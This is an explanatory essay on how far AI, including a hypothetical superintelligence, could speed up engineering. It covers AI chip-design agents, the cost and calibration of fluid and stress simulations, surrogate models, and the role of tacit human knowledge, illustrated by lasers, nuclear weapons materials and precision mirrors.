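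A design scored zero if it gave a wrong output in simulation or took up more than 16 times the original area. For the rest, OpenAI measured how many instructions each design completed per clock tick on programs the models hadn't seen, and multiplied that by an estimate of the fastest clock speed the circuit could use. A design that completed 20% more instructions per tick but had a 10% slower clock would therefore be 8% faster (1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08). For each processor, the fastest design in the tests received the top score of 1.0.

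GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest of the large models, had the highest average on both processors when each model could use about 112,000 tokens per run. All five models scored higher when they designed a processor from requirements than when they improved the existing one.

OpenAI concedes that the models may have done better without the human design because the written requirements let them leave out features of the originals, such as extra instructions and counters that monitor performance. Leaving these out could make a processor faster but less useful. The area limit was also very loose. PicoRV32's designers wanted a compact processor, so a faster one that is ten times the size isn't an improvement by their standard. OpenAI says the test would be closer to real chip design if it had a tighter area limit, required the missing features and checked timing after layout. The scores also don't compare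 the models with human engineers, because the top score is just the best result in the experiment.

### A processor from 219 words

In the OpenAI and AMD projects, people had already decided what each circuit was for. Verkor gave its agent, Design Conductor, more of the job. Engineers wrote a 219-word specification for a simple RISC-V processor, and 12 hours later the agent had produced several complete layouts of the design, which Verkor named VerCore.

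As Krishna and colleagues describe it, the agent wrote a design proposal, reviewed it, then wrote and tested each part in RTL. It ran programs on the simulated processor and compared every result with Spike, a standard simulator of RISC-V processors. In one program, the third value should have gone into register 2 but went into register 5. The agent traced the error to a jump instruction. The processor had already fetched the instruction after the jump and executed it instead of discarding it. The agent fixed such errors, ran the layout software and changed the design again when signals arrived late.

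VerCore reached 1.48 gigahertz in simulation, short of the 1.6 the engineers had asked for. Verkor compares its performance to that of a low-end Intel laptop processor from 2011. Kundu pointed out in *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* that nobody had manufactured it. The layout also uses an academic design kit that imitates a 7-nanometre factory process, so Verkor would have to redo it for a real factory. In July 2026, Embedder and Verkor (2026) announced that VerCore was running on an FPGA, a ready-made chip that users can rewire by loading a file. This shows that the logic runs on real hardware, but not that a dedicated chip would reach 1.48 gigahertz. Neither company appears to have announced a dedicated chip since.

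The agent made some mistakes that an experienced engineer would probably have avoided. It once assumed that fewer lines of dependent code would mean a faster circuit, as if it were writing software. It sometimes produced a much slower processor when the specification didn't limit the average number of clock ticks per instruction. Krishna and colleagues concluded that experienced human architects would remain critical.

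Some engineers objected that the underlying AI models might have seen open-source RISC-V processors in training. This objection applies less to Verkor's next project, a circuit for TurboQuant, because the team knew of no existing hardware for it. TurboQuant is a method of reducing the memory that language models need. In May 2026, Krishna and colleagues reported that a new version of the agent, using newer models, had spent 80 hours designing the circuit. The agent chose the circuit's structure, and it found and corrected an error in the part that calculates exponentials. People still set the clock speed and told the agent to leave out error handling. Because computing power was limited, the full simulation covered only 64 tokens of text, while a real user might supply thousands.

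### Who did the engineering

The AMD work is the best evidence that AI already improves on what expert teams produce. The models found savings in a design that specialists had strong commercial reasons to perfect. But it helped that the circuit's required behaviour was already fixed and that software could easily check each attempt, so the models could try many designs that failed.

People did most of the work that came before and after. At OpenAI, they chose Jalapeño's purpose, guided the models, and relied on standard industry software for sign-off. Ho says AI made his engineers "super productive" but didn't replace them. Synopsys leaves the crucial approvals to people. Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, says AI can adapt a library of standard cells in a single night, a job that used to take eight engineers ten months. But he thinks Nvidia is still "a long way" from having AI design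 a whole graphics chip.

How much the need for human review counts against AI depends on what the reviewers add. Krishna and colleagues report that human review is now the main bottleneck for their agent. The delay is worthwhile if reviewers regularly stop flawed designs from going to the factory. The companies could help settle this by publishing how many serious errors their reviewers catch, but none seems to have done so.

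A superintelligence could probably do the digital part of the work far faster than any team, since it would need only computers, design software and a factory's cell library. Like most chip companies, it could pay a factory to make the chip. It would still wait months for each batch, so its main advantage after tape-out would be needing fewer attempts. That advantage would shrink if it used a new kind of transistor that no factory had measured yet, because it would need access to a factory to make and measure test chips before it could trust its own checks.

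## Simulation in place of physical tests

Chip designers can rely on their software largely because factories have already measured the transistors. If engineers could trust simulations of pumps and aircraft as much, an AI could do nearly the whole project on a computer and build the product once, at the end. This is already close to possible for some products. For others, the simulation takes too much computation, or nobody has made the measurements it needs. A superintelligence could probably reduce the computation a lot, but it would still need someone to make the measurements.

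### How a simulation works

Suppose the pump's designers want to know whether it will lift water 30 metres. They start with the shape of the space the water fills, which they get from the CAD model. *Fluid Intelligence* (Ashton, Brandstetter and Mishra, 2025) points out that CAD models of complex products often contain gaps and overlaps, which can take weeks to repair by hand.

The engineers then choose the governing equations. For water these are the Navier–Stokes equations, which apply Newton's laws of motion to a fluid. The equations need material data, here the water's density and viscosity (how strongly it resists flowing). They also need boundary conditions, which describe what happens at the edges of the space, such as how fast the water enters and how fast the impeller turns.

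Nobody can solve these equations exactly for a shape as complicated as a pump, so the software divides the space into a grid of small cells. Large industrial simulations use hundreds of millions of them. The equations become arithmetic that links each cell's pressure and velocity to those of its neighbours. A program called a solver starts with a rough guess at these values and calculates how far each cell is from conserving mass and momentum. It then adjusts them and repeats the calculation until the imbalance is negligible. Finally, the software adds up the pressures to get the results the engineers want, such as the lift and the power.

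A stress simulation of the motor bracket works in much the same way. The material data are the stiffness and strength of the steel, and the boundary conditions are the positions of the bolts and the weight of the motor.

### Comparing the answer with measurements

A solver can work correctly and still give a wrong answer. The grid may be too coarse, which engineers can check by repeating the simulation with smaller cells and seeing how much the answer changes. The equations, material data or boundary conditions may also not match the real pump, which engineers can find out only by measuring a real one.

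Suppose the simulation predicts a lift of 31.2 metres and the test rig measures 30.0. Model error may not account for the whole difference of 1.2 metres. The rig's instruments might be uncertain by 0.3 metres, the simulation's grid might add an uncertainty of 0.4, and small differences between the drawing and the cast impeller might add 0.5. If these errors are independent, they combine to √(0.3² + 0.4² + 0.5²), or about 0.7. The engineers would then report that the model overestimates the lift by 1.2 metres, give or take 0.7.

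When they compare a model with many measurements, engineers often state the root-mean-square error. They square each error, average the squares and take the square root. If a model's predictions of three speeds are off by 1, 2 and 2 centimetres a second, its root-mean-square error is √((1 + 4 + 4) / 3), or about 1.7 centimetres a second.

Both figures apply only to conditions like those in the test. A model that is accurate at a flow of 50 cubic metres an hour may be badly wrong at 10, when the water no longer follows the vanes smoothly.

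### The cost of calculating every eddy

Most flows that matter to engineers are turbulent. The fluid forms large eddies, which break up into smaller and smaller ones until friction within the fluid stops the smallest. The Reynolds number, *Re*, compares the fluid's momentum with this friction:

*Re* = density × speed × length / viscosity.

The pump's impeller is 0.16 metres across, and its rim moves at about 24.3 metres a second. Water's viscosity divided by its density is about one millionth of a square metre per second, so the pump's Reynolds number is roughly 24.3 × 0.16 / 0.000001, or 3.9 million.

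As the Reynolds number (*Re*) rises, the smallest eddies shrink. The ratio of the largest eddy to the smallest grows as *Re*^(3/4), so the number of grid points needed in each direction to capture every eddy grows at the same rate. In three dimensions, the total number of points grows as (*Re*^(3/4))³ = *Re*^(9/4). The simulation also needs shorter time steps, because fluid shouldn't cross more than about one cell per step. The number of steps therefore grows as *Re*^(3/4), and the total work grows as *Re*^(9/4) × *Re*^(3/4) = *Re*³.

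A thousandfold increase in computing power therefore allows simulation at a Reynolds number only ten times higher, since 10³ is 1,000. If computing power doubled every two years, that increase would take 20 years. Yang and Griffin (2020), in *Grid-point and time-step requirements for direct numerical simulation and large-eddy simulation*, made a more careful estimate for flow along a flat plate, letting the grid become coarser away from the surface, where the smallest eddies are larger. In their estimate the work grows as *Re*^2.91, so a thousand times more computing power allows a Reynolds number about 11 times higher.

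The largest simulation of this kind so far had 35 trillion grid points, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *The new frontier of fluid turbulence simulations* (2026). Even on Frontier, one of the world's most powerful supercomputers, the researchers simulated a plain cube of fluid and used the full resolution only in short bursts. For the pump's 3.9 million, the formula gives nearly 700 trillion points, about 20 times as many. This figure is very rough and could be much too high, because the formula leaves out a constant and the eddies in a pump are smaller and slower than its impeller.

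A superintelligence might design faster computers or find better algorithms. But if it calculated every eddy, the computation required would probably grow in much the same way.

### Cheaper models and their calibration

Engineers rarely need to know what each eddy does, so they calculate some of the flow and estimate the rest. In large-eddy simulation, the software calculates the large eddies and uses a formula for the effect of the small ones. A version that needs less computing also uses a formula for the thin layer next to solid surfaces, where the eddies are tiny. The industry's standard method, Reynolds averaging, calculates only the average flow and estimates the effect of all the eddies.

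Li, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *A formal log(Re)-cost framework for the engineering turbulence problem*, worked out that the computation needed for Reynolds averaging grows only with the logarithm of the Reynolds number. The other rates in this table come from Yang and Griffin and are all for flow along a surface.

| Method | Work grows as | Rise in *Re* with 1,000 times more computing |
|---|---|---|
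| Every eddy | *Re*^2.91 | 11 times |
| Large eddies only | *Re*^2.72 | 13 times |
| Large eddies, with a formula near surfaces | *Re*^1.14 | 430 times |
| Average flow only | log *Re* | practically unlimited |

With Reynolds averaging, raising the Reynolds number from one million to ten million takes only about 17% more computation (log 10,000,000 / log 1,000,000 = 7/6).

Simulating only the average flow is less accurate because the equations contain an extra term for the effect of the eddies, which nobody can calculate from the averages alone. Engineers usually treat this term as additional viscosity, as if the eddies made the water thicker, and use measurements to set the constants. One constant, about 0.41, describes how quickly the flow speeds up with distance from a wall. Experimenters found it by measuring flows in pipes and along plates.

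Models calibrated like this usually work well where the flow follows a surface. They are much less reliable where it separates, or breaks away from the surface, and leaves swirling, partly reversed flow, as happens behind a lorry or over a stalled wing.

Li and colleagues tried to correct one such model with machine learning. They trained two corrections on flow over a row of smooth hills, which separates from the surface behind each crest and rejoins it further down. The training data had a Reynolds number of 5,600, and they compared the predictions with experiments at up to 37,000. Both corrections worked well at 5,600. The first could fit the data without constraints, and its error grew with the Reynolds number until it predicted far too short a region of separated flow. The second had to preserve the measured relation between flow speed and distance from a wall, and its error hardly changed.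 Old measurements therefore helped the model predict conditions outside its training data. But they tested only one separated flow, and they call the result an existence proof, not a universal model.

### Surrogates

A surrogate model is a neural network trained to imitate a simulation. Its developers run the ordinary solver on hundreds or thousands of designs and train the network to predict the results from the shape and boundary conditions. Ashton and colleagues say surrogates can produce an answer in under a second on a modest graphics chip. If the ordinary solver needs three hours per design, testing 10,000 designs would take a single machine about three and a half years, while a surrogate could do it in under three hours. The developers still have to run the simulations that produce the training data.

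*AeroZoo* (Sharpe, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) tests how well surrogates perform on unfamiliar problems, using simulations of the flow around cars, aircraft, machine parts and other shapes. The main tests use 2,816 of the 3,815 simulations, those with a steady average flow. The researchers work at Nvidia, which sells the chips that surrogates run on, and Sharpe designed ISLA, the surrogate that did best.

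On problems similar to its training data, ISLA's average error in velocity was 8.2% of the speed at the inlet. Assuming that the air moved at the inlet speed everywhere gave an error of 44%, so ISLA is already useful for rough comparisons. When Sharpe and colleagues made the solver's grid 1.5 times finer in a small set of cases, the solver's answer changed by only 1.4%, about a sixth of ISLA's error.

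When the researchers left machine parts out of the training data, ISLA predicted the flow around them about as well as before. Its errors were 3.8 to 8.4 times as large when they left out a type of enclosure or an arrangement of inlets and outlets. In unfamiliar enclosures, its predictions were less accurate overall than assuming uniform flow. The surroundings matter because the same object can behave very differently when they change. In one simulation, adding a second inlet made one component of the force on a car about 20 times larger.

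More data might help, but the error falls slowly. On an older set of 500 variations of one car, a network with almost 18 times as many adjustable values reduced the error by less than 3%. Doubling the number of training simulations reduced it by about 12%. At that rate, halving the error would take about 40 times as many simulations, and noise in the training data might prevent the error from falling that far.

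A surrogate also inherits any errors in the simulations it learns from. For instance, *HiLiftAeroML* (2026) provides detailed simulations of aircraft at a Reynolds number of 1.6 million. An airliner landing at 70 metres a second, with a wing 7 metres from front to back, has a Reynolds number of about 33 million, so a surrogate that reproduces every simulation in the collection could still be wrong about the airliner.

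Another risk of fast surrogates is that an AI using one to pick the best of 10,000 designs is likely to choose one whose performance the surrogate overestimates. A careful designer would run the ordinary solver on the leading candidates and then build one or two. *ADEx-FNO* (2026) similarly describes AI as currently a complement to established flow solvers, not an immediate replacement.

### Lee's argument about data

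Timothy B. Lee thinks the need for real-world data is a general obstacle to superintelligence. A reader had suggested to him that AI could master the physical world by practising on a computer, as it did with chess. Lee replies in Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* that a chess program practises on the real game, while an AI that designs rockets in a simulator is solving a different and probably easier problem than designing real ones.

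Lee accepts that simulation works for simple tasks. OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation to solve a Rubik's Cube, and the hand could then solve a real one, though with significant caveats. A rocket is harder to simulate. Nobody can model every atom, so programmers have to decide what to leave out, and to do that well they need to know how rockets fail. Fuel might slosh in a tank and push the rocket off course, or someone might order a part that can't withstand the heat. Lee argues that programmers who understood such a mistake well enough to simulate it could probably just avoid it in their prototypes. If nobody has thought of a failure, the simulator probably won't include it, nor will the design guard against it.

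Lee also uses the driverless-car company Waymo as an example. By 2021 its software had driven 20 million miles on roads and 20 billion in simulation, and Lee credits the real miles with making the simulator good. Waymo's driverless service didn't use freeways when he wrote. It has since started to, but the company collected many more real miles in the meantime, so this is only weak evidence against his argument.

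Lee's argument works best for failures that depend on unknown facts, such as how a new alloy cracks. Sloshing fuel is a weaker example, because it follows from equations much older than liquid-fuelled rockets, and someone only had to think of including it. A superintelligence would presumably overlook fewer such effects. It could also start with more than a century of published accident reports and test results, although companies keep many others secret.

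Simulation can replace full-scale tests once enough data exists, as nuclear weapons show. The United States hasn't carried out a nuclear test explosion since 1992, and it relies heavily on simulation to judge whether its weapons would still work. But it had carried out more than 1,000 tests by then, and it still does smaller experiments. We can't tell from Lee's argument how many tests a superintelligence would need for a new kind of machine.

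### The argument from chaos

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an article for AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that some things would remain unpredictable even with excellent data, because chaos makes small uncertainties grow exponentially. If an error doubles every day, measuring the starting conditions 1,000 times more precisely would add only about ten days of useful prediction, because 2¹⁰ is about 1,000. Measuring them a million times more precisely would add about 20 days.

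According to Heninger and Johnson, this is why weather forecasts become useless after about ten days. Better instruments would help a little, but quantum physics rules out perfect measurement, so no amount of intelligence would remove all of the error.

Turbulence is chaotic, so no simulation can predict where each eddy in the pump will be a minute from now. The buyer doesn't need to know this, because the average lift stays almost the same as the eddies change. P. K. Yeung, who led the Frontier simulation, told Oak Ridge National Laboratory that his team looks for probabilities instead of exact outcomes. An engineer can also use probabilities, for instance to estimate how often the pressure on a vane will exceed a certain level.

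Heninger and Johnson acknowledge that the statistics of simple chaotic systems are often predictable, but they say predictions can fail when the statistics change unpredictably or when a system can settle into several different patterns. Some wings have the second problem close to stalling, because at the same angle the air may either follow the wing or break away from it, depending on what the aircraft did just before.

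Engineers deal with much of this by leaving a safety margin. If a simulation might predict that a bracket can carry 100 kilograms when it really fails at 80, the designers can aim for a predicted strength of 125 kilograms and still be safe at 100. This adds a little steel to a pump, but in a rocket the extra weight reduces the payload, so a more accurate simulation is worth far more. But a margin only protects against the kinds of error the designers expected, so doubling a bracket's thickness doesn't help if sand is wearing away a seal.

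Engineers can also choose designs whose behavior is easier to predict. They can give a body a sharp edge so that the flow always breaks away at the same place, or keep an aircraft well away from stalling. Sensors and motors can continuously correct an unstable machine, as they do in some fighter aircraft that no pilot could fly unaided. Engineers can also test each design in many slightly different simulations, with more friction in one and a weaker material in another, and keep only the designs that work in all of them. OpenAI varied its simulations in a similar way when it trained the robot hand. These methods may reduce performance somewhat, and they still fail if every version of the simulation leaves out the same effect.

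### Does complexity limit what intelligence can do?

Ramez Naam, a technologist and author, expects each further increase in an AI's intelligence to be harder to achieve than the last, because the computation needed for many problems, such as simulating molecules, grows much faster than the size of the problem. For the same reason, a much more intelligent AI might solve only slightly larger problems than people can.

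The essayist Gwern Branwen disputes this in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Many of the mathematical results behind the argument concern exact answers to the hardest cases, which people seldom need. For example, finding the shortest route through thousands of cities can take an impractical amount of computing, but by 2007 a program had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible. Engineers similarly approximate turbulence instead of calculating every eddy.

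Branwen adds that an intelligent agent can change the problem. For example, a warehouse robot that sees poorly can follow markers on the floor. He also argues that small advantages add up. By his calculation, a chess program that should win 94% of its games against the best human player would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. A long engineering project has many steps, so a designer who makes slightly fewer mistakes at each one could end up with far fewer failed prototypes.

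These points seem to refute the claim that complexity would make superintelligence only slightly better than people. They are weaker against Lee's argument, because clever approximations often depend on measurements too. Naam cited protein folding as a problem that can be exponentially hard. Google DeepMind's AI program AlphaFold later predicted the shapes of many proteins accurately without simulating how they fold, but it learned to do so from more than 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring.

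### Where simulation could replace most tests

Simulation can replace most tests where engineers know the equations, have good data on the materials and already know how the product tends to fail. Digital circuits meet these conditions. Antennas, spacecraft orbits, heat flow through solid parts and stress in parts made of common metals meet them fairly well, and flow that follows a surface is often predictable enough too. If a product depends only on these, a superintelligence might need to test little more than the finished product, mainly to catch manufacturing faults.

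Separated flow, combustion and car crashes are harder to simulate. Engineers can already use simulation to reject bad designs, but they need experiments to calibrate the models and check the final choice. A superintelligence would probably have its largest advantage over human engineers on these problems. It could invent better approximations, combine scattered test results, and pick the few most informative experiments. It might then need two or three prototypes where a human team needs ten, though nobody has shown this yet.

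Predicting wear, corrosion, seal leaks and battery ageing will probably depend on physical tests for much longer. These problems often start with tiny flaws or impurities that nobody has measured, and the damage can take years to appear. Simulating materials atom by atom isn't realistic, because a cubic millimetre of steel contains about 85 billion billion atoms, more than two million times the number of grid points in the Frontier simulation. New materials pose the same problem until someone measures them, and complex molecular machines would have almost no test data to start from.

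An AI with a well-equipped laboratory could make the missing measurements, though endurance tests would still take months. Without one, it would do better to use familiar materials and mechanisms, even if newer ones might outperform them. It could still design a very good pump, with a casing slightly thicker than necessary and a type of seal that other manufacturers have already used for years in sandy water.

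## Knowledge that is not written down

Some of what engineers rely on has never appeared in a document or a dataset. A moulder at the pump's foundry may know by touch how hard to pack damp sand around the pattern but be unable to explain it. Philosophers and sociologists call this tacit knowledge. Some people argue that a superintelligence would still depend on human teams for this knowledge, however much it had read. The best-documented cases show that written instructions often aren't enough and that relearning a lost skill can take years, but they are much weaker evidence that only people can learn such skills.

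### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, introduced the idea in the 1950s and later summed it up in the phrase "we can know more than we can tell". *LLMs and practical knowledge* (Barry Smith, 2024) explains that Polanyi concluded from this that skilled people can't fully know the rules they follow, so a pupil has to learn by doing, in personal contact with a master.

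One of Polanyi's examples was cycling. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side. To balance a lean of angle θ at speed *v*, the bicycle has to follow a curve of radius

*r* = *v*² / (*g* tan θ),

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. At 5 metres a second and a lean of 2 degrees, the radius is about 73 metres. At half that speed it is only 18. Cyclists manage this without knowing the formula, and a beginner who memorised it would still fall off. But a computer can measure the lean and correct the steering many times a second, and engineers have built robot bicycles that balance by steering.

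The sociologist Harry Collins later divided tacit knowledge into three kinds in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010). People could write down the first kind but haven't, perhaps because it is secret or they don't realise that anyone else lacks it. The second kind is bodily skill, such as balancing on a bicycle. The third belongs to a community. Cycling through traffic, for example, depends on a shared and changing sense of what other road users will do. Taber notes in a review that Collins compares individuals to parasites that feed on this shared knowledge.

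An AI might get the first kind of knowledge by asking the right question. It would need sensors and a machine that can move accurately to get the second, though the machine needn't work the way a hand does. Collins thinks the third is the hardest for machines, because they don't take part in society as people do.

### Copying a laser

In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) studied how laboratories copied the TEA laser, a new gas laser. A Canadian defence laboratory announced it in early 1970, after two years of secrecy. By the summer of 1971, Collins had found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

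Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory that already had a working laser, or had taken on someone who had worked at one. Collins later added that learning from a go-between who had never built the laser wasn't enough.

Secrecy explains part of this. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that what you publish is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". But the laboratories with working lasers didn't fully understand them, so they couldn't tell visitors everything that mattered. One British group built what looked to them like an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't get it to work, and gave up.

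In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins describes a detail that a laser's circuit diagram didn't show. The laser needed a heavy capacitor (a device that stores electric charge), and someone working from the diagram would naturally put it on the bench. The wire from there to the top electrode would be so long that its inductance, which resists sudden changes in current, would stop the laser from working. Someone who had seen a working laser would build a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. An electrical engineer can estimate a wire's inductance from its length, so an AI that thought to check the inductance could have worked this out without seeing a working laser.

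In another case, a British laboratory didn't know that a difficult skill was unnecessary. It had received equations for the shape of the electrodes, along with the impression that the shape had to be very accurate, and found the electrodes impossible to machine. Another British laboratory succeeded with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American one with lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins estimates that sharing this information could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

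Collins allows that a laboratory using only published sources might build the laser by reinventing it. One British and one French laboratory were no more than six months behind the Canadians in building a more advanced version, which suggests that capable teams can sometimes find the missing details themselves.

Other delays have been much longer. Russian scientists measured the quality factor of sapphire (roughly, how long it keeps ringing when struck), but nobody in the West could repeat the result until the summer of 1999, about 20 years later. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, attributes at least some of that delay to tacit knowledge.

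### Skills that fade without practice

Skills disappear if the people who have them retire without training anyone, even if copies of their documents survive. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that even nuclear weapons could be partly "uninvented" if designers stopped work and trained no successors, because a later generation with all the documents would still have to reinvent much of what the designers knew.

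Their evidence includes interviews with nearly fifty current and former members of weapons laboratories, and the history of the first bomb. In 1942, physicists thought the theory was so well understood that the new laboratory at Los Alamos would need little more than 40 people. Less than three years later, MacKenzie recounts in *Knowing Machines*, it had about 3,000 technical staff. Part of the growth came from a decision to purify plutonium there, but the physicists had also badly underestimated the practical engineering. Some of the best scientists in the world made this mistake, which is a reason to doubt that great intelligence would make practical details trivial.

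The Soviet Union set out to copy the American atomic bomb from a detailed description supplied by a spy. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* reports that the copy took four years, slightly longer than the original. Britain also took longer than the Americans had, although several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb. But both countries also had to build an industry to produce the nuclear material, and the war had devastated the Soviet Union, so the dates alone don't show how much of the time was spent relearning skills.

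The United States had to relearn how to make Fogbank, a classified material in the W76 warhead, when it refurbished the weapon. GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, investigated delays in the refurbishment. The government had made Fogbank in the 1980s but kept few records of the process. By 2000, when the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began the refurbishment programme, nearly all the staff who knew how to make the material had retired or left, and only a small pilot plant remained.

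NNSA knew this was a serious risk. An internal review of an earlier programme had warned against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again". NNSA planned to open a new plant early enough for two years of practice, to experiment in the pilot plant in the meantime, and to develop a substitute that was easier to make. But it moved money from the pilot plant to other programmes, dropped the substitute because it was confident it could make Fogbank again, and opened the new plant about a year late.

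In March 2007, NNSA found that the final batches had problems. It finished the first refurbished warhead in September 2008, a year late. The difficulties cost $69 million: $22 million to fix production, $23 million to develop the substitute after all, and $24 million to keep an assembly plant ready.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that GAO's findings show terrible management rather than a lack of expertise. Both seem to have mattered. The lost knowledge made Fogbank hard to produce, and bad management left too little time to relearn how to make it. The first finished warhead came about two and a half years after the plant opened, so NNSA's original estimate of two years was fairly good.

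Los Alamos later reported that the people who made Fogbank in the 1980s hadn't known about one of the conditions their process depended on. If so, neither perfect records nor interviews with every retired worker would have revealed that condition. Some of what people call tacit knowledge may be conditions that happened to be right without anyone knowing.

### Zeiss's mirrors

In Noahpinion, Noah Smith gives the example of the German company Zeiss, which makes the mirrors for the most advanced chipmaking machines. He writes that if one of these mirrors were the size of Germany, its biggest bump would be a millimetre high. On a mirror half a metre across, the bump would be about 0.6 millionths of a millimetre high, or two or three atoms.

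Smith says nobody knows how Zeiss makes its mirrors, not even the people who work there. He thinks a huge number of employees each use their own little techniques, often without noticing, so the knowledge is spread across the whole organisation. His main evidence is that China hasn't copied the mirrors. In his view, China would have stolen the method if it could fit on a blueprint, or paid a few former employees millions if they could explain it.

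He cites no study of Zeiss, and a rival might fail for other reasons. It would need unusual polishing and measuring machines, some of which nobody sells, and a lot of money. ASML, the Dutch company that builds the chipmaking machines, paid €1 billion in 2016 for just under a quarter of the Zeiss subsidiary that makes the mirrors, partly to support further development.

In December 2025, Reuters reported that a Chinese team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machine. It produced the right light but hadn't yet made working chips, and precision optics remained one of the main obstacles. This suggests that a team can achieve a lot by hiring insiders, and that the optics are especially hard to copy. It's unclear whether the team lacked the skills or the equipment of Zeiss, which makes ASML's mirrors. Former ASML engineers wouldn't necessarily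 know how Zeiss polishes them.

### Does "not written down" mean out of reach?

Barry Smith thinks AI models won't be able to handle the features of science that Polanyi identified. He argues that skilled work depends on judgement that nobody can turn into rules, and that AI built on a purely rational picture of knowledge can't come close to imitating it.

One of his own examples suggests otherwise. English speakers pronounce the "th" in "this" and "thing" differently, and few of them know the rule. Speech software trained on recordings also gets this right, without anyone writing the rule down. Modern AI learns mostly from examples. It needs enough of them and some way to tell good results from bad ones, but not an expert who can explain the skill.

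Polanyi also used the example of trainee radiologists, who gradually learn to see structures in X-ray images that at first mean nothing to them. Barry Smith lists reading medical scans among the tasks at which he believes AI will never succeed. But in 2025, a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, called MASAI, reported that radiologists who used AI found 29% more breast cancers than those who didn't, and did 44% fewer readings. The trial tested AI as an assistant, not a replacement. Still, the software had clearly learned a good deal of a skill that Polanyi thought people could acquire only through practice with an expert.

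Radiology is a favourable case for AI because hospitals store millions of images and eventually find out which patients had cancer. No comparable archive exists for packing sand or polishing mirrors. An AI that needed such a skill would have to learn it by recording people at work or experimenting, hire people who have it, or find a way to do without it.

### Recording people at work

Noah Smith suggests that American companies refining rare earths, a group of metals that are hard to separate, could give their workers smart glasses and gloves and put sensors throughout their plants. AI would look for patterns in the data and suggest small changes to the process. Many changes would fail, but the companies would keep the ones that worked and try again. He thinks this would depend less on high intelligence than on handling large amounts of data quickly.

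Robots can already learn simpler skills from recordings of people. For EgoMimic, presented in 2025, a team led from Georgia Tech used camera glasses to record people doing tasks such as folding shirts and packing groceries, then trained a robot on these recordings together with demonstrations on the robot itself. An extra hour of the recordings improved the robot's performance considerably more than an extra hour of robot demonstrations, and the recordings are much easier to make.

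Robots also improve with practice. In late 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence reported on robots that learned from demonstrations, human corrections and their own attempts at tasks such as assembling boxes and making espresso. Compared with less complete training, this more than doubled how much the robots got done on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved their failures.

An expert craft may be harder to learn from recordings than a task like folding a box, where anyone can see whether the result is right. A polisher, for example, may respond to a slight change in resistance that a camera can't record, and may not learn until the next measurement whether the response was right. Force sensors would help, but someone has to know where to put them. No published test seems to have shown an AI learning an expert industrial craft mainly from recordings of the people who practise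 it.

Glasses and sensors are cheap compared with a factory. Getting the workers to cooperate is probably the larger obstacle, since they may suspect they are training their replacements. Recordings also can't capture techniques the workers don't know. If Chinese refiners have built up their techniques over four decades, as Noah Smith says, recording American refiners won't reveal them. Most of the improvement in his example would have to come from the experiments.

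### Rediscovery by experiment

Suppose a foundry process has 20 settings, each of which can be high or low, giving 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations. Statisticians have known since the 1940s how to estimate each setting's effect with only 24 trials, as long as the effects mostly add together. The foundry needs more trials if they don't, for example because damp sand is a problem only on cold days. If the setting that matters isn't on the list, these trials won't identify it.

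Random variation adds to the cost. Suppose 90% of castings are good and the foundry wants to know whether a change has raised this to 92%. A common rule of thumb gives the number of castings needed with each method as

*n* ≈ 16 *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²,

where *p* is the average share of good castings and *d* is the improvement. This gives 16 × 0.91 × 0.09 / 0.02², or about 3,300 with the old method and 3,300 with the new one. Even then, the foundry would have only about an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. A factory that makes 500 castings a week would need about three months. A workshop that makes 300 mirrors a year would need about 22 years.

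More informative measurements can make such a test much shorter. If the workshop measures each mirror's roughness instead of just passing or failing it, and the change improves roughness by half the usual variation between mirrors, it needs only about 64 mirrors with each method, which would take about five months. A superintelligence could also use physics to rule out most possible changes before trying any, but it would still have to make some mirrors.

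### Hiring people, or removing the need for them

An AI with money could hire people who have the knowledge. This is often the quickest route, and it works even when they can't explain their skill, because they can still use it. But such people may be scarce. When MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote in 1995, the United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced weapons designers. Experts' time is also limited. The British laboratory that helped most of the others with their lasers became less accessible over time because its staff found the enquiries a burden.

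A single expert may also know only part of the process, or may depend on colleagues and equipment left behind. If the knowledge is spread across a whole organisation, the AI would do better to buy from that organisation than to hire a few of its staff, but the organisation could refuse to sell.

The remaining option is to replace the skilled step with a process that doesn't need the skill. Glassmakers used to grind and polish plate glass to make it flat. In the 1950s, the British company Pilkington learned to float molten glass on molten tin, which made both surfaces smooth and flat without grinding. Developing the process took seven years and about £7 million, including more than a year in which the full-size plant made only unusable glass.

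Substitution can also fail. In a second warhead programme that GAO examined, NNSA tried to develop an alternative to a plastic it thought it couldn't reuse. The attempt added $11 million to the programme's cost. NNSA never made a version that met all the requirements, but eventually avoided the problem because the military dropped one of them. A superintelligence might find substitutes faster, but for a new material it would again lack the measurements that make simulation trustworthy.

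### How fast each side learns

Human teams start with far more tacit knowledge than an AI would, but they have to keep passing it on, and they sometimes lose it. An AI might keep what it learned indefinitely, and it could copy a skill from one machine to another. If a skill takes 2,000 hours of practice, training 100 people takes 200,000 hours. A hundred identical machines that pooled their experience might need only 20 hours each, or 2,000 in total. This is a best case, because it assumes that the machines can all practise at once and learn something different from every attempt. Some steps, such as waiting for a casting to cool, would also take as long as they do now.

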